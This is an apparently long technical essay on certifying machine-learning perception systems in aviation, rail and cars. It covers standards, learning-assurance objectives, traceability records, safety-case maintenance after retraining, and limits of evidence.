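Aircraft software developers usually follow DO-178C, and railway software developers in Europe follow EN 50716. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) shows that trained models cause the same difficulties with traceability, code coverage and reviews under both standards as under ISO 26262. These difficulties come from machine learning itself, so the car industry could not have avoided them by writing ISO 26262 differently.

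Aviation organisations are writing objectives for trained models, while railway developers still have to build most of the assurance argument themselves.

### Where the trace stops

EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, and SAE International, a US engineering standards body, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee first published a statement of concerns. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), summarises the main concern. In conventional software, people design the code to be read and audited by others, and the source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, the training process produces the low-level design, which does not trace directly to functional needs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly told Asia-Pacific regulators that requirements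 passed down from level to level may not fully describe how such a system behaves.

Suppose a camera system warns pilots about to land of a vehicle on the runway. As with the pedestrian detector, the trace from the requirement stops at the network as a whole. An auditor of ordinary code can look for unintended behaviour in lines that trace to no requirement. This doesn't work for a network, because none of its individual weights trace to a requirement.

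The gap matters less for the least critical software. At Level D, the argument that Holloway and Graydon reconstructed from DO-178C goes directly from high-level requirements to executable code. From Level C upwards, DO-178C also has objectives for low-level requirements and statement coverage, and a trained model breaks the argument at both points.

### The machine-learning constituent

The joint committee's draft standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its unit of assurance is the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. In the runway system, the constituent would include the network, the code that resizes the camera images and the code that removes duplicate detections, but not the warning sound.

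Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* how the machine-learning constituent fits between existing standards. Engineers assess the aircraft's hazards and write system requirements much as they do now. The draft then covers the constituent's requirements, data, training and verification. After that, DO-178C and its hardware counterpart apply unchanged to the software and hardware that run the model. The committee calls this a W-shaped process because it adds a second V to the usual V of design and testing. After integration, engineers have to compare the trained model with the version on the aircraft's computer, because they cannot verify the match by examining the software and hardware separately.

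The draft's objectives depend on how a failure would affect safety. Developers must first carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they can't use the draft if the result is above Level C, which covers failures with a "major" effect, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload. ISO 26262 sets no such limit on machine learning. In its first issue, the aviation draft also excludes reinforcement learning and models that keep learning in service, and it leaves out human factors and information security. Aviation is dealing with the unsolved problems partly by keeping machine learning out of functions where errors would do the most harm.

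SAE International and EUROCAE also describe a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, although they equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some errors. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold. A runway detector that misses 1% of vehicles would then be correct if the requirement allowed at most 2% and incorrect if it allowed at most 0.5%. This definition avoids the car industry's problem of deciding whether a miss belongs under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. It does not make the threshold easier to choose, and the draft leaves that choice to the system level.

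The standard has not been published yet. According to Thomas and Conrad, the committee originally planned to publish it at the end of 2024. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The target for the supporting information and use cases is June 2027. If both dates hold, the first applicants will have the objectives about six months before the committee's worked examples.

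### Learning assurance

EASA has meanwhile published its own objectives. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. EASA presents the objectives as usable but not definitive, and can refer to them in individual certification projects until formal rules exist. Like the draft standard, EASA's initial policy excludes Levels A and B and accepts only supervised learning that finishes before deployment.

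Its central concept is learning assurance, the planned, systematic work that justifies confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting constituent should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new inputs and be robust. The definition covers both the quality of the process and the performance of the product. Under ISO 26262, people have to infer much of the product's performance from the quality of the process.

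Two of the objectives, applied to the runway detector, might lead to these claims:

| EASA objective | Claim | Evidence | What the applicant must justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04: quantify how well the model generalises | With 95% confidence, the detector misses a vehicle in at most 2% of images in its operating conditions | A test on landings that developers kept out of training, with a statistical bound | The landings are independent and represent the operating conditions |
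| LM-06: document the changes between the training and operating environments, and show that they do not degrade the model | The network on the aircraft detects vehicles as well as the trained network did | A comparison of both versions on the same images | The permitted differences are harmless |

For LM-04, the team could use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. If n independent test cases give an average miss rate of p, then with confidence 1 − δ the true rate is at most

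p + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Suppose the detector misses the vehicle in 1% of 20,000 test images. With δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.9 percentage points, so the bound is 1.9% and the claim appears to hold. But if the images come from 200 landings, 100 from each, many are nearly identical. Treating each landing as one independent case gives n = 200, which raises the second term to 8.7 percentage points and the bound to 9.7%, nearly five times the limit. Both calculations meet the wording of LM-04 because both produce a quantified bound, but only the second supports a claim about new landings, and it shows that the team needs more data.

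Bezzecchi and colleagues also mention theoretical analyses based on a model's complexity. For large networks, the resulting bounds are often too loose to be useful, and some exceed 100%. EASA wrote the objective before there was a settled way to meet it. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a two-year research project called MLEAP then looked for concrete means of compliance with the learning-assurance objectives.

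LM-06 deals with a smaller problem that is easier to test. The aircraft's computer may store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. Even if both versions of the network miss the vehicle in 200 of the 20,000 images, 50 of the 8-bit version's misses could be new, and all 50 could come from one landing at dusk. The team should therefore compare the results image by image and decide in advance how many may differ, and under what conditions. LM-06 requires evidence that the model has not degraded, but the team has to argue what counts as degradation for this aircraft.

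The other objectives that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe follow the same pattern. DM-07 and DM-08 concern data quality, including the labels, and LM-02 and LM-05 concern suitable metrics and independent test data. If developers want certification credit for the training process, LM-03 requires them to qualify the training tools. EASA prefers them to rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the fixed model that will run on the aircraft.

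EASA has since started turning the guidance into rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes this as the first of two steps, with a second proposal, planned for 2026, to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards such requirements. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a person may not be present during the operation.

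### The American approach

The FAA began with individual products. The best-known example is a function from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The function is Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training and its test results in a white paper. The company and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules and recorded that in an issue paper, the FAA's usual document for settling a novel certification question.

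This case was easy both because criticality was low and because the original algorithm can presumably calculate the right answer for any input. That gives testers a complete specification, which a runway detector lacks. The agreement shows that a neural network can satisfy existing rules, but it is weak evidence that the same approach would work for a camera.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is also concerned about ED-324, because the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements based on six characteristics:

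- precision, meaning how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data;
- behaviour inside and outside the ODD;
- the expected error when the model is in use;
- statistical confidence in the output;
- sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- completeness of the data.

They would then have to show that the deployed system meets those requirements. For the runway detector, much of the evidence for LM-04 could also be used to show this, so the two authorities may differ less in practice than in their strategies.

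The FAA's June 2026 study, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, reviews verification methods and ways to limit risk during flight. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, which supports writing new objectives instead of extending the existing ones. It also recommends more research, particularly on real-time monitoring and how people interact with AI. The recommendations in its abstract do not include assurance cases. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so it ended before the first SAE ballot on the draft standard closed.

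Another report sponsored by the FAA is about arguments. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, use the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route for software that existing standards cannot cover. An applicant has to argue that a product has three properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is the behaviour that people need.
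- Correctness: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product beyond the defined behaviour does no unacceptable harm.

Their hypothetical system uses cameras and neural networks to align the aircraft with the runway's centre line after touchdown. They assume it is Level A, which the first issue of ED-324 would exclude. Innocuity is the hardest property to argue for a network because developers cannot identify extra behaviour by looking for untraceable code, so part of the argument has to come from the rest of the aircraft. The GE team also places a requirement on the flight management system that receives the network's output.

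The report tests the argument's structure better than it tests the supporting evidence. When the team scored four candidate systems, it gave "publishability" a weight of 9 and the maturity of existing verification evidence a weight of 0. The report's conclusions do not represent FAA policy.

### A driverless regional train

A driverless train on an open line has to detect obstacles that a driver would otherwise look out for. EN 50716 mentions AI but, as Thomas and Conrad explain, gives no guidance on when developers may use it or how they should certify it. The German research project safe.trAIn tried to fill this gap for a regional train. Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens describe the resulting method in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025).

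The project started with a list of 22 AI safety concerns, which are known properties of AI that could make a system less safe. Developers break each concern down into goals for their own system, write a verifiable requirement for each goal, and assign it to the stage of development that can produce the evidence. For "lack of robustness", the chain might look like this:

- Goal: the train still detects people on the track in heavy rain.
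- Verifiable requirement: the detection rate in heavy rain is at most two percentage points lower than in dry weather.
- Stage: training and verification of the model.
- Evidence: a robustness test on images of both conditions.

The process around this chain links it to railway approval. The system and safety activities follow EN 50126, the railway standard for reliability and safety, while the machine-learning activities draw on AMLAS. Evidence from both goes into one safety case, which an independent assessor examines before the train enters service. An approval authority can therefore keep its usual process, although part of the argument addresses a list of concerns from research instead of the clauses of a railway standard.

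Zeller and Schnitzer identify ways to address 17 of the 22 concerns, including robustness tests, checks on labels and trials on test tracks. They consider one other concern irrelevant and could not demonstrate that the project had dealt with the remaining four:

| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Differences between synthetic and real data | A method that shows the differences are small enough |
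| Unreliability in corner cases | Ways to find the corner cases and reliably detect unfamiliar scenes |
| Uncertainty | The project did not address it |
| Changes in the data during operation | Monitoring methods exist, but the project had not applied them |

These four are serious even though they are few. A train rarely meets a person on the track, so developers probably need synthetic images for the situation that matters most. The 17 are only partly reassuring, because the paper mostly names suitable methods and does not report thresholds or test results for them.

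The project set aside the concern about "concept drift", a change over time in what the model has to recognise. Zeller and Schnitzer reason that people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. They are right about people, but a regional train can run for 30 years, and the objects people bring onto the track may change in that time. Electric scooters, for example, were rare at level crossings 15 years ago. A reviewer can dispute the project's decision only because the list required the team to record it.

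The team could generate much of its evidence automatically, but experts still had to decide whether some results were good enough, because it is often unclear how a concern affects the safety of the whole train. Zeller and Schnitzer recommend that railway specialists, safety engineers and AI specialists together set the thresholds for acceptable results. They also warn that the list may be incomplete and say teams should extend it for their own systems.

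Thomas and Conrad suggest a way to repair part of the broken trace. Developers would divide the ODD into very small parts, called micro-ODDs, and write a requirement for each, much as Shahbeigi and colleagues do with larger subsets. They could then use explainability methods to find the parts of the network that help meet each requirement. This might link requirements to the inside of the model again, but it would show only which parts contributed on the images the developers examined. Thomas and Conrad call the solution partial and expect most safety-critical systems to need further protection, such as a conventional component that checks the network's output.

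### How reliable is a train driver?

EU rules let developers judge whether a new railway risk is acceptable by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. No code of practice exists for safety-critical machine learning, and driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run on protected track. For explicit estimation, the safe.trAIn project considered a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate, which would mean missing one obstacle in 100.

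Engineers have also discussed basing the detector's requirements on the performance of a human driver. Assuming that a driver makes one error per 1,000 hours leads to demanding requirements. But Thomas and Conrad cite an accident study which found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, and they conclude that the requirements could be much lower.

Avoiding a collision takes more than seeing the obstacle. A train travelling at 120 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 560 metres to stop. If the driver notices a car 300 metres away, the driver has detected it correctly, but the train will still hit it. The same would happen with a perfect detector that had the same view. The 30% figure therefore can't serve directly as a required detection rate. Developers would have to compare drivers and detectors on the same scenes, at distances where braking could still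 make a difference.

### Who supplies the objectives?

In December 2026, the answer depends on the field and, in aviation, on the continent:

| Field | Objectives written for learning | What the applicant's argument has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | None in ISO 26262; ISO/PAS 8800 has them | Reasons for each refined requirement, and its limits |
| Aviation in Europe | Yes, in EASA's guidance and the draft ED-324, for Level C and below | Thresholds, and reasons why the test data are sufficient |
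| Aviation in the United States | No published set; the FAA agrees the evidence project by project | Requirements for the model, and an acceptable way to show compliance |
| Rail | None | The list of concerns, the requirements and the thresholds |

Published objectives mainly protect against omissions. An aviation team that forgets to compare the trained network with the one on the aircraft will find that check in LM-06. EN 50716 has no clause about whether synthetic images resemble real ones, so a railway team that forgets to check this won't find it in the standard. Published objectives also make it easier for a regulator to treat two applicants alike.

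However, a fixed list of objectives fits some systems badly. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, assessed one system against both EASA's objectives and the Overarching Properties. Many of the objectives did not apply, while the argument based on the properties exposed defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. One system is too few to show that either approach is better. An applicant could also use both, first working through the objectives to find missing evidence, then looking for reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

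## How are the links recorded and kept current when a model changes?

Developers meet an objective with evidence about one version of a model, and the next training run produces a different version. This is true whether the objective comes from ISO/PAS 8800, EASA or a railway team's own list. ISO 26262 and UL 4600 both call for developers to analyze what a change affects and then update the safety case. *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) reports that the standards give no specific guidance on how to do this, and that companies still did it by hand, which is expensive and prone to error.

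### What goes into a link record

Engineers can find the links that a change affects only if they recorded enough about each one. A record for the imaginary pedestrian detector might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause and edition | ISO/PAS 8800:2024, Clause 12: verify that the AI system fulfils its requirements |
| Claim | V1: on an average drive within the ODD, the detector misses at most 5% of pedestrians |
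| Rationale | The test measured misses at the threshold the car uses. With 95% confidence, the miss rate is at most 4.9%, counting each drive as one independent case |
| Evidence | Test report 31, revision B |
| Model | Version 4.2, with a fingerprint of the weights file and the detection threshold |
| Data | Training set 11; test set 7 (1,000 drives) |
| Context and assumptions | C1 (city streets in daylight, up to 60 km/h); A1 (camera mounted as specified) |
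| Owner | Head of verification |
| Status | Accepted on 12 May 2026; reopen if any entry above changes |

The 4.9% comes from the same inequality as in the runway example. The detector missed 1% of pedestrians on average, and √(ln 20 / 2,000) adds 3.9 percentage points.

The record should include a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model file, because somebody may retrain the model and keep the name "4.2". It should also include the threshold, because raising it increases the miss rate even if the weights stay the same. One report can support several claims, so each link needs its own record and rationale.

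The record also depends on a link between the ODD and the data. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes describing the ODD as a set of scenarios and mapping each scenario to the data points that show it. Developers could then list the scenarios that have too few images and the images that fall outside the ODD. The traceability matrices that would connect this mapping to EASA and ISO objectives are still planned.

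### Claims and artefacts in SACM

A supplier and a carmaker with different tools need a common format to exchange an argument. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that sets software-modelling standards, defines one called the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). A metamodel specifies which kinds of element a model can contain and how they can connect. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* gives a translation, which works like this for the small argument about braking:

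| GSN | In the example | SACM |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | G1, G2 | Claim |
| Assumption | A1 | Claim marked "assumed" |
| Context | C1 | Claim marked "axiomatic", or a reference to an artefact if the context is a document |
| Solution | Sn1 | Reference to an artefact |
| "Supported by", between goals | G1 to G2 | Inference from G2 to G1 |
| "Supported by", from goal to solution | G2 to Sn1 | Evidence link from Sn1 to G2 |

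The arrows change direction because in GSN, G1 is supported by G2, while in SACM, G2 implies G1. Context fits less well, because it is odd to store a description such as "city streets in daylight" as a claim that could be true or false.

OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, a proposed annex for SACM 2.4, treats every context and solution as an artefact. If the supplier's tool follows SCSC and the carmaker's follows the annex, the two tools will store C1 differently, and a search for claims that mention daylight may find C1 in only one of them.

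SCSC's conversion script also mishandles some goals in argument patterns. It has one rule for goals with unfilled placeholders and another for goals that still lack support, but none for goals with both problems, which are common in unfinished patterns. The script converts these goals into claims marked with neither problem, so a reader could mistake them for finished claims.

### Storing the standard's clauses

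Neither translation has an element for a clause, an ASIL or the strength of a recommendation. A team can store ISO 26262 as an artefact and attach it to a claim, but a program then cannot determine which requirements apply at ASIL B.

The European research project OPENCOSS addressed this for cars, trains and aircraft. *Model-Based Specification of Safety Compliance Needs for Critical Systems* (de la Vara, Ruiz and colleagues, 2016) describes the project's metamodel for standards. The metamodel has elements for requirements, activities, roles, artefacts and techniques, each with a field for the clause it comes from. Other elements record the integrity levels and recommendations, roughly one for each cell in a standard's tables.

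A team selects a baseline from the model of the whole standard, keeping the part that applies to its project. It then maps its own items to the baseline and justifies each mapping. A mapping can be partial, and the team can also record that nothing matches. For the detector, a report of 100% code coverage would map only partially to the coverage requirement, whereas an ordinary compliance table would probably mark the requirement as met.

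OPENCOSS also has a metamodel for arguments, so the mapped items can include claims, although the paper's examples are mostly about documents. The researchers tested the metamodel against 37 standards, in three industrial case studies and in a workshop with practitioners. These tests are good evidence that it can represent clauses from many industries, but they don't show whether engineers map those clauses correctly. De la Vara and colleagues accept that a model of a standard is still an interpretation. Eclipse OpenCert's *Documentation* covers a later tool package from the partners in AMASS, another European project.

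One computer-security format uses the link between a requirement and a claim as its basic unit. CycloneDX Assessors Studio, a security assessment tool, defines a claim as a statement about whether a specific entity meets a specific requirement. Such claims belong in a conformance argument, so developers who adopted the format would still have to write claims like V1 themselves.

### Following a change through the argument

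*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by Kelly and McDermid, gives rules for tracing a change through a GSN diagram. A change to evidence challenges the claims that rely on it, then the claims above those. A change to a context element challenges the claim it is attached to and every claim beneath, because they all inherit the context. The engineer first traces the effects of the change upwards, then repairs the argument from the top down and checks whether the repair has undermined any other part of it.

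Kelly and McDermid give the example of a reactor control system that must respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest test took 2.4 seconds. Engineers then found a flaw in the analysis tool that invalidated the analysis. The tests still supported the 5-second claim with a wide margin, so the team could correct the tool and repeat the analysis without starting the argument again. Kelly and McDermid recommend such margins, and independent kinds of evidence, as protection against future changes.

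The rules are deliberately pessimistic, so they flag anything a change might affect and an engineer decides what it does affect. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reason whenever the engineer decides there is no impact, since a wrong decision hides the damage from everyone who comes later. The rules can also miss effects, because GSN doesn't show when one item of evidence depends on another.

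Tools can do some of the checking. CrESt's *Checkable Safety Cases* describes claims of fixed types that software compares with the engineering models. If someone deletes a safety goal, for example, the software flags the claims that still refer to it. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) turns each item of evidence into a number or a logical formula. Software can then recheck a condition such as "miss rate at most 5%" after every training run, but it can't determine whether 5% is safe.

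Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, developed a method specifically for trained models. When a component's input space (the range of inputs it has to handle) changes, their tool analyses the effect on other products of the safety work, such as datasets and performance requirements, both qualitatively and quantitatively. It then identifies which parts of the argument for the data's sufficiency are affected and recommends what the safety engineers should do.

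For the imaginary detector, adding night to the ODD would be such a trigger, and the tool should then flag the claim that the images cover the ODD. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed would make every test result out of date but leave the input space unchanged, so it would need a separate trigger.

Cârlan and colleagues built the method into FASTEN, a safety-engineering tool, and showed that the analysis can run on a realistic component, a pedestrian detector for automated driving. Measuring its accuracy would require comparing its results with experts' judgments on a set of real changes and counting the affected claims that the tool missed.

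### Retraining with night images

Suppose the developers add 40,000 night images to the training set and retrain the detector. What they have to redo depends on whether the carmaker also wants the system to work at night:

| Item | ODD remains daylight only | ODD now includes night |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports for V1 and G2 (missed people and false detections) | Lapse; repeat the tests on daylight drives | Lapse; night drives needed too |
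| Evidence about the training data | Lapses; check the new labels | Lapses; also show that the images cover night conditions |
| Comparison of the trained network with the one in the car | Lapses | Lapses |
| R3: false detections rarely last for five images | Repeat the analysis | Repeat it with headlights and reflections |
| R4: waiting for five images leaves time to brake | Repeat the braking tests | Review the claim; people may come into view later |
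| R1 and R2: the wording of the five-image rule | Stand | Stand, after a recorded check |
| Safety goals and ASILs | Stand | Review the ratings for driving at night |
| Clauses that reopen | ISO/PAS 8800, Clauses 8, 11, 12 and 13 | Also Clause 9, the ISO 21448 analysis and Part 3 of ISO 26262 |

In the last column, the developers have changed C1, so everything that inherits it counts as challenged under Kelly and McDermid's rules. Even R1 and R2 therefore need a check, although an engineer can clear them in a few minutes.

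The daylight tests are easy to skip, because nobody meant to change how the detector works by day. Suppose the new network misses 1.3% of pedestrians on the same 1,000 drives, up from 1%. The bound would rise from 4.9% to 5.2%, and V1, a claim about the conditions the detector was approved for, would no longer hold, even though the detector had improved at night.

Researchers differ on how much of a safety case can be kept after retraining. *Transfer Assurance* says current practice requires a full assessment and a new safety case, because even a small change in the data can affect the model unpredictably. It argues that the effort should be proportional to the change. Developers can keep much more of the case with the template by Salay and colleagues, which links errors in single frames to crashes. Its claims depend on the perception task and its test sets don't depend on the network, so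 developers only have to recalculate or recheck the limits on the miss rates, and the numbers higher in the argument follow automatically. This seems right for the structure of the argument, but it is too optimistic about the test sets if developers use them repeatedly.

For example, if a team tests 20 retrained networks on the same 1,000 drives and releases the best one, part of its good score will be luck. To keep 95% confidence for whichever network it selects, the team can replace ln 20 in the bound with ln 400. The margin grows from 3.9 to 5.5 percentage points, so a selected network that misses 1% of pedestrians has a bound of 6.5% and fails V1. If the developers also chose the night images by studying failures on the test drives, that correction is too small and they need new drives.

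*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that changes to ML components will almost certainly need extra verification, and assumes that the usual procedures are adequate for changes to conventional ones. A change to one component can also undermine a claim about another, so components that have not changed may need attention too. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli studied a learned controller together with a monitor that triggers emergency action. They found that further training could make the controller's behaviour safer but the vehicle less safe, because the monitor became less effective. If the detector has a monitor for unfamiliar images, the developers should test the two together again after retraining, even if the monitor's code has not changed.

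### A new edition of the standard

A new edition of the standard has almost the opposite effect of a model change. When ISO publishes the third edition of ISO 26262, the conformance argument lapses, or at least the assumption that its clauses are current. The test report for V1 is still accurate, and the car is as safe as it was before.

Kelly and McDermid treat a revised standard as a challenge to a context element. If the developers attached "ISO 26262:2018" to their top claim, the rules flag the whole argument. With the edition in each link record, they can compare the two texts and sort the links:

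- If only the number has changed, as when 5.4.6 became 5.4.2, they update the reference and no claim reopens.
- If the wording has changed, they review the claim and the rationale. The evidence may still be enough.
- If a requirement is new, they need a new claim, and perhaps new tests.
- If a requirement has gone, they retire the conformance link but keep the evidence wherever the safety argument still uses it.

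OPENCOSS supports this kind of comparison because its mappings between standards can mark two requirements as equivalent, partially equivalent or not equivalent. The same approach would work for the move from ISO/PAS 8800 to ISO 8800.

A new requirement can also expose a weakness in the safety argument. Kelly and McDermid mention the aviation rule on thrust reversers that deploy in flight, introduced after the crash of a Lauda Air airliner. Besides adding a claim of conformance to such a rule, developers need to check whether their own hazard analysis overlooked the same danger.

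### Language models as drafters and reviewers

Much of this work is reading and comparing long documents, an obvious task for large language models. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers. Each model reviewed four published assurance cases, including one for an infusion pump and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. They used four review criteria and three prompt styles, and ran every combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

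One of the researchers then scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 did best overall when its prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example review. Its average scores differ sharply between checks of form and judgements about the argument:

| Criterion | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form: duplicate labels, circular arguments, claims without support | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
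| Sufficiency: whether the premises are convincing enough for the conclusion | 1.1 | 2.15 | 3.0 |

The reviews in the second row were the most informative but only moderately useful, which is a reason for caution about fluent text. One review, generated by DeepSeek-R1, included the objection that operational test logs might not support two claims if the logs did not cover both design and operation. The objection is reasonable, but the model had only the text of the argument, so an engineer would still have to open the logs. The models' output also included criticism of supporting documents that the researchers had not provided.

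Even when checking form, all four models missed some duplicate labels and some unsupported claims. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both goals labelled G3 in the infusion-pump case lacked evidence, but one of them had it. An ordinary program can find every duplicate label and every unsupported claim in a structured file, so there is little reason to use a language model for these checks.

The models also rated the quality of the assurance cases themselves, but they hardly agreed. Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. The experiment had no list of known defects to compare the reviews with, so it can't show what share of the real problems the models found. Models from late 2026 are far more capable and would probably invent fewer details, but they still couldn't judge a test report they hadn't received.

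Yu and colleagues describe work that used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to generate assurance cases from formalised argument patterns, and other studies that used language models to look for defeaters. They also cite a critical review by Graydon and Lehman (2025), who concluded that more research is needed to establish whether language models can do assurance work at all. Yu and colleagues do not list mapping a standard's clauses to claims among the uses of language models. Such mapping would be harder to check than drafting, because a plausible but wrong link looks just like a correct one.

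An engineer usually approves each suggestion as a safeguard, but older research gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. In the workshop proceedings edited by Antoniol and colleagues, one team recalls an experiment in which analysts corrected software-generated tables of links. The results contradicted the researchers' expectation that the analysts would improve the tables. An engineer who writes the rationale for a link before seeing the model's version would at least have something to compare it with.

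## Does a complete set of links show that the component is safe?

Suppose every requirement of ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 that applies to the pedestrian detector has a claim, every claim has evidence, and every record matches the current model. That is good support for a conformance argument. To conclude that the risk is acceptable, the developers must also assume that the standards cover every important hazard, that each link is sound, and that there is enough evidence behind each claim. The table can be complete even if one of these assumptions is false.

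### How a full table can mislead

A hazard may be missing from the standards. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, describes changes to an image that a person would barely notice but that make a network give a completely different answer with high confidence. Someone could design a poster that makes the detector report a pedestrian in the road, and the car would brake with a lorry close behind. The five-image rule would not help, as with the picture on the bus. Graydon and Holloway note in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that safety standards traditionally exclude deliberate attacks. A table built only from such standards has no row for the poster, so checking for empty rows will not reveal the missing hazard.

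A link may also be present but weak. The detector has to find people who are partly hidden, and the usual evidence is a good score on a test set that includes such people. Burton and colleagues examined this kind of evidence using a small network trained on street scenes. They identified parts of the network that respond to the lower half of the body, then masked the lower half of the people in 383 test images. Masking reduced how often one of these parts was active from about 85% of cases to 5%.

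The experiment shows why a single score for partly hidden people is not enough. If umbrellas cover the heads of most partly hidden people in the test set, a network that relies on legs could pass and then miss people standing behind parked cars. The experiment does not show that this network misses people whose legs are hidden. Any network that uses legs at all would react as this one did, and in the published example it still found a woman whose lower half was masked.

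Even a sound link may have too little data behind it. Suppose the claim is that a detector misses at most 1% of wheelchair users, and it finds all 40 wheelchair users in a test set of 20,000 pedestrians. The test measures the right thing, but a detector that misses 7% of wheelchair users would still find all 40 in about one of every 18 such tests. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the developers would need to test the detector on 299 different wheelchair users with no misses.

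Weak links are easy to overlook partly because engineers call the item at one end "evidence". McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, argue that the word implies that the item is true and that it supports the conclusion. But an item is evidence only for a particular conclusion, and usually only in combination with unwritten background beliefs. McCardel and colleagues suggest finding these beliefs by imagining a well-informed opponent who accepts the evidence but rejects the conclusion, and asking what that person must believe.

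For the partly hidden pedestrians, the opponent might accept the score but believe that few people in the test set had their legs covered. If the developers disagree, they add their view as a premise, which then needs its own support. This would be a good way to write the rationale in a link record. McCardel and colleagues advise against trying to make the argument airtight, because the extra premise needed would usually be too strong.

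According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), an argument is valid under UL 4600 if evidence supports every claim and factual, objective data support the evidence. The score on partly hidden people is factual and objective, but under this definition the assessor still has to decide whether it supports the claim.

### Four questions about a test result

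Burton and colleagues propose a separate confidence argument at each of six points in the safety case for a trained model. Two of these points depend on the whole system: whether the assumptions about the ODD and other components are valid, and whether the performance required of the model is enough for safety. The other four concern the training process, the training data, the test data and the test results.

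For the last two, they define what a test result has to contribute:

if E(s) > T, then ρ > P.

Here E(s) is the result measured on a sample s, and T is the target for that result. ρ is the actual probability that the model meets its safety guarantees on inputs that satisfy the stated assumptions, and P is the probability that the safety case requires. The developers can observe E(s) but not ρ, so they have to argue that one indicates the other. Burton and colleagues divide this into four claims:

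| Claim | Question about partly hidden pedestrians | Weakness of ordinary test sets |
|---|---|---|
| The sample can reveal the relevant faults | Would a network that depends on legs fail the test? | An overall score may hide a systematic fault |
| The sample represents the real inputs | Do parked cars and prams hide people in the test as they do on the road? | The test data probably share biases with the training data |
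| Reaching T indicates that the model reaches P | Does a good score on images mean that the car detects people in time? | The test conditions may differ from those in the car |
| The result extends to all inputs | Does it hold for causes of failure that nobody has thought of? | The size and distribution of the dataset limit what it can support |

The questions also apply to other techniques. A proof that slight camera noise won't change the answer does well on the first question for faults caused by noise, but it doesn't address a network's reliance on legs. Burton and colleagues therefore expect developers to combine several kinds of evidence, each of which must reach its own target, so a good robustness result cannot make up for a poor test score.

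The formula only describes what the developers must show, without giving values for T or P. It is useful because it lets an assessor reject a test report for a specific reason, such as bias shared with the training data, instead of calling it "insufficient".

### Acceptable risk as part of the argument

The required probability P depends on how much risk is acceptable, and many arguments leave that level implicit. Developers can instead put two claims about acceptable risk directly under the top claim. The first is that the detector meets a numerical limit, with a stated level of confidence. The second is that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which requires developers to take any measure whose cost is reasonable for the safety it adds.

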